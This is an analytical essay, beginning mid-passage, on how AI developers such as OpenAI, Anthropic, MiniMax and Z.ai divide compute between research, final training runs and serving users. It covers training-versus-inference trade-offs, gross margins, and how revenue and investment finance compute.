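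MiniMax's share is less certain. Its video model Hailuo 02 could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train, and that uncertainty alone would put the company's final-run share between about 16% and 48%. Without the Hailuo models, Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That estimate is too low because they removed the cost of Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the cost of the research behind them. They call the error bars on all three companies' shares wide.

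The spending figures have problems too. The $141 million for MiniMax supposedly covers twelve months, but Epoch AI's company data show $142 million for the last nine of them. If the $141 million covers only nine months, a full year's research cost more and MiniMax's share is below 22.6%. Z.ai's $216 million includes only fees paid to outside compute providers. Adding the cost of its own hardware would lower Z.ai's share.

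Despite these problems, final runs probably did not take most of the research compute at any of the three companies. The differences between the companies are much less certain.

### Companies that learn from the frontier

A company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip some of the experiments. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Because the data covered only three companies and had wide margins of error, Denain and Wu left the question open. The evidence from MiniMax is also weak, because its share is close to those of the other two companies when the Hailuo models are excluded.

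Moshi's development somewhat supports the prediction, since the final run took a larger share of compute for the standard language model than for the novel speech model. But the same team built both, so this is evidence about how novelty affects the share, not about how followers differ from leaders.

The final-run share may also be a poor measure of how much a follower saves. A follower can catch up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) suggests that distillation could make compute several times more productive, and that about 4 billion tokens can be enough to distill DeepSeek's R1. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for the final run as well as replace experiments. If a follower halves the compute it uses for both, it saves half its research compute, but its final-run share stays the same.

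Followers still need to experiment. The same essay points out that MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on final runs, and that distillation probably can't replace large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts.

### Counting investment in capability and service to users

Counting only final training runs greatly underestimates how much a developer invests in capability. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs were about 7% of compute spending, while research as a whole was 74%. By this measure, a developer that replaced one large final run with a year of experiments would also appear to have cut its investment, even if it spent the same amount and learned more. McCandlish makes a related argument that regulation should consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

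Counting all inference as serving overstates the share of compute a developer devotes to users. Serving took about 26% of OpenAI's compute bill in 2024. If a third of its research compute had gone to running models for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and tests, inference would have been 51% of the bill. OpenAI hasn't published the actual fraction. The error grows as developers do more reinforcement learning and train on longer answers.

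Some research compute goes to safety work rather than to expanding capability. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Anthropic's figure for one week in July was 6%, which is conservative because it excludes projects that improve both safety and capability.

With distillation, one company's serving compute can help develop another company's model, and better records at a single company can't show this. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Anthropic's chips produced those answers for an outside user, so the compute belongs in its serving share. If MiniMax trained on the answers, the same compute also helped develop MiniMax's model, but it isn't counted in MiniMax's research compute.

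## Training more or running longer: the trade-off for a single model

A developer can often reach the same performance either by training a model more and using less compute per answer, or by training it less and using more compute per answer. The developer trains the model once but uses compute for every answer, so which option takes less compute in total depends on how many answers the model will give.

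### Ways to make the trade

The most common way to trade extra training compute for lower serving compute is to train a smaller model for longer. In 2022, DeepMind researchers published the Chinchilla scaling laws, formulas that predict pretraining loss from the number of parameters and training tokens. For a fixed amount of training compute, the predicted loss is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more tokens, which takes more compute during training but less for each answer. Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, or about 286 per parameter.

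Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated how much smaller the model should be. For a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to process 2 trillion tokens for users, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on more data would save 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17% of the total. These figures imply that training rises from about 4.8 to 5.5 × 10²² operations, while inference falls from 5.2 to 2.8 × 10²². The group also trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that quality kept improving, but more slowly than the usual formulas predict. Very small models may therefore save less than the calculation suggests.

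Developers can also produce a smaller model by pruning, which means training a large model and then removing parameters that contribute little to its output. They spend compute on training the large model but only have to run the smaller one.

Repeated sampling makes the opposite trade, using less training and more work per answer. The model attempts a problem several times, and a checker picks out a correct attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that is right 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of success with 20 attempts and a 99% chance with 90. This works well for computer programs that must pass a set of tests, or for proofs that software can verify. For an essay or a medical question, checking may take as much work as answering. The usual measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved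 if any attempt is right. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) points out that this measure doesn't include the work of reliably finding the right attempt.

Developers can combine a small model with repeated sampling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared models with the same training compute and the same inference budget per token. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model solved 49.9% of the problems, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 455 million parameters, solved 27.3%. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts with the small model and about two with the larger one. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, though none of the models had more than a billion parameters. Because the training and inference budgets were fixed separately,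 the experiment shows how to design a model for a given inference budget but not how to divide compute between training and inference.

The last method is long reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step uses tokens, and the model needs training to use them well. Toby Ord reports in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that a hundredfold increase in inference often raises scores on reasoning tests from about 20% to 80%. On other tasks, long reasoning can be an inefficient use of compute. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) found that reasoning models' answers were 7 to 15 times as long as those of ordinary models of the same size. On general multiple-choice questions, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute.

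### The cheapest mix

Let T be the cost of training a model, c the cost of one answer and N the number of answers the model will give. Suppose that performance stays the same as long as

T^a × c^b = constant

where a and b measure how much performance depends on training and on work per answer. The developer wants to reach that performance at the lowest total cost, T + N × c.

If it raises training by 1%, it can cut the cost of each answer by about a/b percent. The training bill goes up by 1% of T, and the inference bill goes down by a/b percent of N × c. More training pays for itself until the two amounts are equal, which happens when

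T ÷ (N × c) = a ÷ b

If a and b are equal, the developer should use as much compute for training as for generating all the answers. If a is twice b, it should use twice as much for training as for the answers.

Combining this with the first equation shows that the best amount of training compute grows in proportion to N^(b/(a+b)), which is the square root of N when the exponents are equal. In that case, doubling the number of answers raises training compute by a factor of only 1.41. Total inference compute rises by the same factor, because each answer uses 29% less compute.

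Suppose a developer expects to give a billion answers. It could reach its target by spending $100 million on training and 40 cents per answer.

| Plan | Answers | Training | Cost per answer | All answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 1 billion | $100 million | 40 cents | $400 million | $500 million |
| Cheapest if a = b | 1 billion | $200 million | 20 cents | $200 million | $400 million |
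| Cheapest if a = b, twice the answers | 2 billion | $283 million | 14 cents | $283 million | $566 million |
| Cheapest if a = 2b | 1 billion | $200 million | 10 cents | $100 million | $300 million |

The rule applies to spending in dollars. If an operation costs three times as much during inference as during training, because the chips are idle for longer while data loads from memory, then equal spending buys three times as many operations for training as for inference.

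### Where the equal-split argument came from

In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI collected evidence on how far several techniques could shift compute between training and inference. A later Epoch AI essay reproduces their estimates, which the table below shows as multiples. The last two columns come from applying the rule above to these estimates.

| Technique | Change in training | Opposite change in inference | a/b | Training's share of the cost |
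|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, trained for longer | 16× | 5× | 0.6 | 37% |
| Pruning | About 10× | About 10× | 1 | 50% |
| Search over possible moves in games | 40× | 40× | 1 | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10× | 28× | 1.45 | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 2 | 67% |

Villalobos and Atkinson could not quantify the trade-off for chain-of-thought reasoning. As a rule of thumb, they concluded that each technique could cut either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten while increasing the other by somewhat more than a factor of ten. Combining two techniques usually gives less than the sum of their separate effects, especially if both work in the same way, as pruning and training a smaller model do.

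In 2024, Ege Erdil used this work to explain why a year of inference at OpenAI seemed to take about as much compute as training one leading model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A leading model was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and a training token takes about three times as much compute as an inference token, so training one took about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens.

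Erdil argued that developers have a reason to use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If using ten times as much for training cuts the compute needed for inference to a tenth, the company can use 10 units for each and reduce its total from 101 to 20. By the same argument, a company that uses nearly all its compute for training can reduce its total by training less and using more for inference.

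The conclusion doesn't depend on the exponents being exactly equal. For one use to get ten times as much compute as the other, a/b would have to be 10 or 0.1, and no ratio in the table comes close. Small errors in the split also waste little compute. In one of Erdil's examples, a is twice b and a developer splits 300 units of compute evenly. Moving to the right ratio would save only about 17 units.

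The table gives the average rate at which each technique trades training compute for inference compute over its whole range, but the best split depends on the rate at the point the developer has reached. These rates differ greatly for smaller models trained longer. A Chinchilla model already uses the least training compute for its quality, so making it slightly smaller adds almost nothing to training compute, but each further reduction adds more. In the example from Sardana and colleagues, the best plan spends about twice as much compute on training as on inference, even though the table's average implies that training should use less. In their larger example, with 10 trillion tokens of demand and the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model, the ratio of training to inference compute is about 1.3.

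### Reasoning models and the exponents

Most estimates of the exchange rate between training and inference put a/b between 1 and 2. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) made one of the earliest measurements, using the board game Hex. It found that each tenfold increase in training compute could replace a roughly 15-fold increase in the compute used to search for moves during play, which gives an a/b of about 1.2. For language models, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 100 usually takes 100 to 1,000 times as much inference compute, so a/b is between 1 and 1.5. Its ranges for mathematics and coding allow a value as high as 2.

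*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a newer estimate, based on reasoning models. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best model in each group needed to reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. The best model trained with about 10²⁵ operations needed 111,300 tokens, and the best trained with a tenth as many needed 1.6 million. The essay gives an a/b of 1.4, but those token counts differ by a factor of 14, which implies an a/b of about 1.2.

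Tokens are also a poor measure of compute, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If both groups followed the Chinchilla ratio, the models with a tenth of the training compute would have about a third as many parameters. Their 14 times as many tokens would then take only 4.5 times as much compute, and a/b would be about 0.7. Different ways of analyzing the same data put training's share of compute between 40% and 58%. The groups probably also differ in the quality of their training methods, and the comparison doesn't separate that effect from the effect of the amount of compute.

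Increasing reinforcement-learning compute seems to replace much less inference compute than increasing pretraining compute by the same factor. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it published one chart of scores against reinforcement-learning compute and another of scores against inference compute. Ord measured the slopes and found that the reinforcement-learning slope was half as steep, so matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in inference compute would take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. He also estimates, partly from Jones's work, that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute is worth roughly a thousandfold increase in inference compute, although Jones's own figure of a 15-fold increase in inference for each tenfold increase in training gives only a 225-fold increase.

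The rule also applies to more than two uses of compute, each of which should get a share proportional to its exponent. Ord's estimates correspond to exponents of 3 for pretraining, 2 for inference and 1 for reinforcement learning, so the mix that needs the least compute would be 50% pretraining, 33% inference and 17% reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would then take a quarter of the training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) measured the best share of training compute for reinforcement learning directly and found that it rose from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% at 680 million. Both figures are close to a quarter, but these models are so small that the agreement could be a coincidence.

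Developers expanded reinforcement learning so quickly, despite its poor returns, because it initially cost little compared with pretraining. When it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts without numbers on the horizontal axis. It also cites experiments in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope for reinforcement learning. The objection is good, but doubling the exponent for reinforcement learning would only lower inference's overall share from 33% to 29%.

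A more serious problem for the formula is that reinforcement learning also teaches a model to make good use of longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in one of Ord's examples. More training can therefore make it worthwhile to use more compute on each answer, whereas T^a × c^b = constant treats training and inference only as substitutes. The formula still describes how to reach a fixed level of performance efficiently, but it doesn't predict how much compute a developer will use per answer after training has made harder tasks possible.

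Training also changes the exponents. Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, studied repeated sampling in a simplified mathematical model, where the failure rate falls as a power of the number of attempts. With an exponent of 0.25, 100 attempts cut failures by a factor of about three, and with an exponent of 0.5, by a factor of ten. Training raises the exponent up to a limit that depends on how many problems are intrinsically hard. Levi advises training until the exponent stops rising, then using additional compute for more attempts.

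Difficulty matters in language models too. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with one about 14 times larger, giving the smaller model enough extra inference to equalize total compute. Extra inference tended to work better on easy and medium questions or at low volume, and the larger model on hard questions or at high volume. Volume matters because the compute saved by training the smaller model is spread over all its answers. If a model generates only 0.16 tokens for every token of pretraining, the smaller one can use about 258 times as much inference as it otherwise would. If a model generates 22, the smaller one can use only about 16 times as much.

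Extra inference eventually stops helping. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off in every release period, although newer models could usually use more tokens before that happened. Epoch AI likewise says the trade-off works within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude. If a developer has already made its model as small as it can and demand keeps growing, more training no longer reduces the compute needed per answer. Inference could then take most of the compute, even though the rule worked well at lower volumes.

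### Why a company's split can be far from even

A developer has to choose a model's size and training length before it knows how many people will use it. Suppose the developer in the worked example planned for a billion answers but got four billion. It would spend $200 million on training and $800 million on answers, so training would be 20% of the total. If it had predicted demand correctly, it would have spent $400 million on each. Its total spending is therefore 25% higher than necessary, and overestimating demand by the same factor would lead to the same percentage increase. A developer can therefore have a very uneven split while spending only modestly more than necessary, and it can reduce the extra spending by replacing the model with a smaller one.

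N also depends on c. Sardana and colleagues assume that models of equal quality attract equal demand, but note that a smaller one may attract more because it answers faster. Better models also cut demand for older ones, and a developer can spread the cost of training only over the answers a model gives before it is replaced. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o4-mini took about 43 million tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, in April 2025. GPT-5.2 took about 5 million that December. At the models' prices, the cost of reaching that score fell by about a factor of three in eight months.

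The split in a given year also depends on when a company trains and serves each model. Suppose it trains each model the year before serving it, uses equal amounts of compute for the two, and triples its compute budget with each generation. In any year, it uses 3 units of compute to train the next model for every 1 unit it uses to serve the current one. Training therefore takes 75% of that year's compute, even though each model's compute is split evenly.

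The formula's largest omission is experiments. T covers only the training of the model that users get, and final runs are a minority of research compute. If a developer uses as much compute for its final run as for serving, and final runs make up 10% of its research compute, then research takes 10 of every 11 units, or 91%. The formula also leaves out the benefits of experiments, which can lead to better methods that reduce the compute needed to train and serve later models.

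The rule covers only final training runs and serving, which together took about a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving as on final runs, though many of the answers came from models it had trained earlier.

N can also differ from the number of answers on a company's own serving bill. It includes answers to the company's researchers, which count as a research cost, and for an open-weight model it could include answers that run on other companies' chips. The developer may still train an open-weight model for longer to make it cheap for others to run, and its own accounts would then show a lot of training and very little serving.

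OpenAI's nearly even split in 2025 was between serving and all research, not just final training runs. If final runs were still a small part of that research, the company spent far more on serving its models than on training them, and the nearly even split had a cause other than the one Erdil proposes.

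## How serving users pays for capability

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no company uses all its compute for training because it would then have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy more compute the next year. A company that only served its current models would fall behind its competitors and lose its customers.

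### One turn of the loop

A developer uses its chips to serve paying users. It covers its costs from that revenue, adds money from investors and lenders to whatever is left, and buys more compute. It then uses part of its larger supply of compute for research, which produces better models. These models earn more per chip, because customers pay more for their answers or because each answer takes less compute.

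The amount of compute a developer gains in a year is:

new compute = (reinvested operating surplus + outside finance) ÷ price of compute − retired chips

The operating surplus is revenue minus all operating costs, including those of the existing fleet and staff. The reinvested part is what the company spends on more compute rather than saves. Outside finance is the money from investors and lenders that the company spends on compute that year, which can be much less than it raises. The price of compute is the cost of adding one unit. Retired chips are those that wear out, become obsolete or go back to their owner when a lease ends. If the surplus is negative, outside finance has to cover the loss before it can pay for new chips.

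The hypothetical developer from earlier earns $15 billion from its 40 serving units. After $12 billion in costs, it has $3 billion left, enough to buy 10 units. If it retires 10 old units in the same year, the fleet stays at 100. Another $12 billion from investors would buy 40 more units and raise the fleet to 140.

If the investors don't invest, what happens the next year depends on how much the research improved the company's models compared with everyone else's.

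| Revenue per serving unit in the second year | Revenue | Surplus | Units bought | Units retired | Fleet at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises 20%, to $450 million | $18 billion | $6 billion | 20 | 10 | 110 |
| Stays at $375 million | $15 billion | $3 billion | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Falls 20%, to $300 million | $12 billion | $0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |

A 20% change in revenue either doubles the surplus or wipes it out, because costs stay the same. It also changes the return on the $12 billion investment. If revenue per unit rose 20%, the second year's surplus with 140 units would be $9.2 billion, $3.2 billion more than without the investment. If revenue per unit stayed the same, the investment would add only $2 billion a year.

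Most developers rent their compute. At $100 million a year per unit, $15 billion would rent 150 units for a year instead of buying 50, but the company would need another $15 billion to keep renting them the next year.

### Revenue per dollar of compute

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its compute bill. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company brought in about 40 cents in revenue for every dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in early 2025, and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The spending includes research as well as serving users.

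Moving chips from research to serving could raise this ratio without any improvement in the models, but it can't explain the whole increase. If serving took 40% of the compute bill in early 2025, as it did over the full year, each dollar spent on serving brought in about $1. By mid-2026, each dollar brought in $2.08 even if serving took the entire bill, and about $6 if it took a third.

Better models probably account for much of the increase, but a shortage of capacity might too. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve in spring 2026, and a company with customers waiting can keep its chips busy without cutting prices. The filing doesn't separate these causes. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that it omits how many tokens Anthropic processed for customers and the revenue and cost per token.

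Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the ratio fell to 1.72. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, though he also mentions claims that demand is seasonal. If he is right about quality, customers react to a lost lead within months. Price cuts had a smaller effect. Sacra reports Anthropic's estimate that they lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. The ratio fell mainly because short-term compute was expensive.

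### Inference gross margins

Inference gross margin is the share of revenue left for research, staff and new chips after paying the cost of serving users. Companies define that cost differently, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Cost of serving | Gross margin | Type of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $3.7 billion | $2.65 billion | 28% | Leaked audited accounts |
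| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $7.5 billion | 43% | Leaked audited accounts |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | $3.5 billion | 39% | Press report on a shareholder document |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | Press report |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | At most $5.6 billion | At least 52% | Calculated from the IPO filing |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | At most $9.9 billion | At least 42% | Calculated from the IPO filing |
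| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $53 million | $38 million | 28% | IPO documents, compute only |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $27 million | $9 million | 67% | IPO documents, compute only |

OpenAI's annual margins come from accounts published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* (Zitron, 2026). *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026) gives the 2026 figure, citing The Information, and a margin of 33% for the first quarter of 2025. The margin therefore improved between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But if both documents define the cost in the same way, a margin of 33% in the first quarter of 2025 and 43% for the whole year implies an average of about 44% over the last three quarters, and the margin had fallen below that average by early 2026.

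Anthropic's filing gives no gross margin, but it shows that the company spent 48% of its second-quarter revenue on compute. Some of that compute went to research, so the margin on serving customers was above 52%, counting only compute costs. That rules out the estimate of about 44% for the quarter in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), unless PitchBook included large costs other than compute.

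The headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, in The Information, gives a figure at the other extreme. If 85% is the gross margin for the first half of 2026, serving cost about $2.4 billion, or 27% of the compute bill. This fits Downing's interpretation of the filing, in which serving took less than a third. Anthropic's margin has almost certainly risen since 2025, but how far depends on the same unpublished split.

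Sales through cloud companies make comparison with OpenAI even harder, because only Anthropic counts the customer's full payment as revenue (Futurum Group, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Suppose a customer spends $100, the cloud company keeps $20 and serving costs $40. A developer that counts the full $100 as revenue and pays both costs reports a 40% margin. If the cloud company instead runs the model on its own chips and passes on $20, the developer reports $20 of revenue, no serving cost and a 100% margin. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, so the accounting could make a large difference.

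### Profitable models at a company that loses money

Amodei told Patel that a company can lose money even when each of its models is profitable. In his example, a model costs $1 billion to train. The next year it brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, so it earns $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company spends $10 billion training a successor and loses $7 billion. He stressed that the numbers were illustrative.

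The model in the example earns back three times its training cost. If the successor had cost less than $3 billion, the company would have made a profit that year. It lost money instead because training costs rise tenfold between models. By this account, the losses should end when training costs stop growing so quickly.

Whether real models earn back their cost depends on what the cost includes. OpenAI had about $5.6 billion left from its 2025 revenue after subtracting the cost of revenue. That is more than 11 times the roughly $480 million that Denain and Wu estimated for its final training runs in the year to March 2025. But it is only slightly more than the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024, and less than the $7.8 billion its accounts show for research and development. The two larger costs are the fairer test because they include the experiments the models depended on.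 Work from 2024 may keep earning money after 2025, but the $5.6 billion also doesn't subtract the $5.7 billion OpenAI spent on sales and marketing in 2025.

Anthropic's results fit Amodei's account better. In the first nine months of 2026, its revenue exceeded its total spending on compute, including research, by $14.4 billion. That is about three and a half times what it spent on research compute in 2025. The comparison overstates the return on the 2025 research, because work done in 2026 also improved the models sold that year, and because the surplus doesn't subtract the cost of staff or commissions to cloud companies. Even so, the surplus is large enough that Anthropic's earlier research very likely paid for itself.

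Patel objected that a developer has to keep training new models, because if it stopped, it might have two months of profit before its margins disappeared. Amodei replied that training will eventually reach the largest scale the economy can support. Companies would then spend about the same on each new model as on the last, while better methods continued to improve the models. He also expects only three or four large developers, with models different enough for each to keep a positive margin, as in cloud computing.

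Patel's objection is a good reason not to use model-by-model profits to predict what a company would earn if it cut research. In the invented developer's table, a company whose models fall behind loses its entire surplus in a year. But Amodei's argument only requires research costs to grow more slowly than revenue. Anthropic met that condition in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue grew 144% and its whole compute bill grew 64%. It didn't in the third quarter, when revenue grew 47% and the bill grew 77%.

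Amodei also described a company in a steady state. It spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for serving and half for training. The serving half supports $150 billion of revenue, so the company makes $50 billion. His numbers imply a simple rule. If the compute bill is B, the research share is r and the inference gross margin is m, then serving costs (1 − r) × B and revenue is (1 − r) × B ÷ (1 − m). Revenue exceeds the compute bill when

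r < m

In the example, r is 50% and m is 67%. Anthropic failed this test in 2025, with a research share of 60% and a margin of 40%. OpenAI also failed, with a margin of 43% and a research share that Epoch AI estimates at about half. OpenAI's research share may have been higher, because Zitron's documents show payments to Microsoft of $10.6 billion for research and development and $6.0 billion for cost of revenue. A company that passes still has to pay its staff and find the money to expand.

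Amodei doesn't think a company fully controls r, because it orders compute in advance and demand then determines how much is left for research. If demand is lower than expected, the company has plenty of chips for research but makes a loss, while higher demand raises profits and moves chips from research to serving. By this account, OpenAI's nearly even split in 2025 may have reflected how well it predicted demand more than any target. Developers still have some choice, since they can limit customers' usage, as Anthropic did in spring 2026, or rent more chips at short notice. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this short-term compute helped turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third.

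### What serving brings besides revenue

Users show a developer which tasks people want done and where its models fail, and some of their requests become training data. Coding sessions are especially useful because the tests at the end show whether the model succeeded. But the customers who pay the most may contribute the least data, since business contracts often forbid training on their material. Consumption-based sales, which include customers' use of the models through their own software, made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

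Serving users also builds habits, though the evidence that they last is mixed. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. That growth happened during a boom and doesn't show that customers would stay if a competitor's model were better. According to Sacra, companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them when a new release changes which model is best for a task. Subscribers who have connected their files and built a history with one assistant may be slower to switch.

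Customers can help finance compute both through what they pay and because revenue makes it easier to raise money. In February 2026, Anthropic raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. It then announced that revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025. In May it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, giving up 6.7% of the company, compared with 7.9% in February.

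Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a spring 2026 memo in which OpenAI told investors that it could serve more customers because it had more capacity than Anthropic. Investors who accept that argument fund more capacity, which slightly strengthens OpenAI's claim. OpenAI would still eventually need enough customers to use that capacity.

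### Free users

Free users take up serving compute without paying, so a developer has to earn the cost back in other ways. Suppose 10 of the invented developer's 40 serving units handle 100 million free users. Those units cost $1 billion a year, or $10 per free user. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, or about $192 after serving costs. About 5% of free users would have to subscribe for a year to cover the cost of the rest.

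Free service costs much more when capacity is short. The developer's other 30 serving units earn $500 million each from paying customers. If more paying customers were waiting, switching the 10 units that serve free users to them would bring in up to $5 billion. If the developer had spare chips, it would give up only the chance to use them for research by keeping the free service.

Advertising is another source of revenue. OpenAI, which had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, has tested ads in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude ad-free. In its memo, OpenAI presented free and generous access as a benefit of having more compute than its competitor, but that access also means OpenAI needs more compute to earn the same revenue.

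How a developer accounts for free users also affects its gross margin. The invented developer's margin is 73% if it counts the cost of serving them as a cost of revenue and 80% if it counts it as marketing. OpenAI's 2025 accounts list $527 million paid to Microsoft under sales and marketing. If that money paid for free users' compute, counting it as a cost of revenue would lower OpenAI's margin from 43% to 39%.

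### When customers' money is enough

A developer can maintain its compute without outside funding if its operating surplus from serving users is large enough to replace retired chips, and it can expand if money is left over. Neither MiniMax nor Z.ai was close to doing this in 2025. After paying for inference compute, the revenue each had left could cover only about a tenth of its research compute.

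OpenAI also depends on outside finance. Its gross surplus of $2.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 covered about a quarter of its $8.6 billion in research and development. It used up $3.7 billion of cash that quarter, but its cash and securities rose from $40 billion to more than $73 billion, mostly because of a funding round in March. 龙 reports that the company expected to use up $25 billion of cash in 2026 and $57 billion in 2027. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected an $856 billion compute bill and $278 billion of cash burn (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If the two totals cover the same years, investors and lenders would have to provide an amount equal to about a third of the compute bill.

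Anthropic is harder to classify. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, while its two funding rounds raised $95 billion, about 14 times as much. By these totals, Anthropic looks about as dependent on investors as OpenAI.

But Anthropic has spent little of the money. It had raised about $141 billion by October and still had about $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Tully (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that the company spent only $482 million on equipment and other capital investment in the first half of the year. Anthropic rented most of the compute it used in 2026 and covered the rent with customers' payments. The outside finance term in the equation was therefore close to zero for the year, despite the two funding rounds.

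Investors' money still helped in two ways. Part of the $6.6 billion was interest earned on that money, which US accounting rules count as operating cash flow. Anthropic earned $2.4 billion in interest over the nine months. If it received all of that in cash, its business provided about $4.2 billion. The large bank balance also made Anthropic's promises to pay for future compute more credible.

Anthropic's quarterly profits vary too much to show that the business could do without that support. In July, *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) forecast a third-quarter profit of more than $1 billion. Anthropic instead reported the $567 million operating loss, though it would have made about $1.4 billion without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations.

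Anthropic's existing contracts require it to pay $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026, mostly for compute. Its third-quarter compute bill was equivalent to $39.5 billion a year. Customers could cover the extra $30 billion if revenue keeps growing quickly. If it doesn't, Anthropic will have to start spending the money it raised.

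## Buying future compute: contracts, uncertain demand and limits on supply

A developer has to order most of its compute before it knows how much its customers will want because, as Amodei told Patel, building or reserving a data centre takes a year or two. He illustrated the risk with Anthropic's own growth. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, after growing roughly tenfold a year, and at that pace would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. A company that ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, on five-year contracts, would owe $5 trillion. Amodei said it would go bankrupt even if revenue reached $800 billion.

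The further ahead a developer buys compute, the more an error in its forecast of revenue growth matters. If revenue grows fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it is 16% below the forecast after three months and 75% below after two years. A developer can correctly forecast what models will be able to do and still misjudge when the revenue will arrive. Amodei was confident that extremely capable AI would arrive within a few years, but he thought large revenues might follow one, two or even five years later.

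In 2026, by contrast, revenue grew faster than expected. Epoch AI (2026) reports that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. At that rate, revenue would grow 7.5 times in a year, compared with 4.7 times in 2025.

### Who loses money if demand is weak

Most of Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that many customers can cut their usage or end their contracts with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract. It has offered discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, puts Anthropic's own minimum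 commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft at no less than $276.2 billion. Anthropic must pay for this capacity even if it doesn't use it, but only as the cloud companies deliver it.

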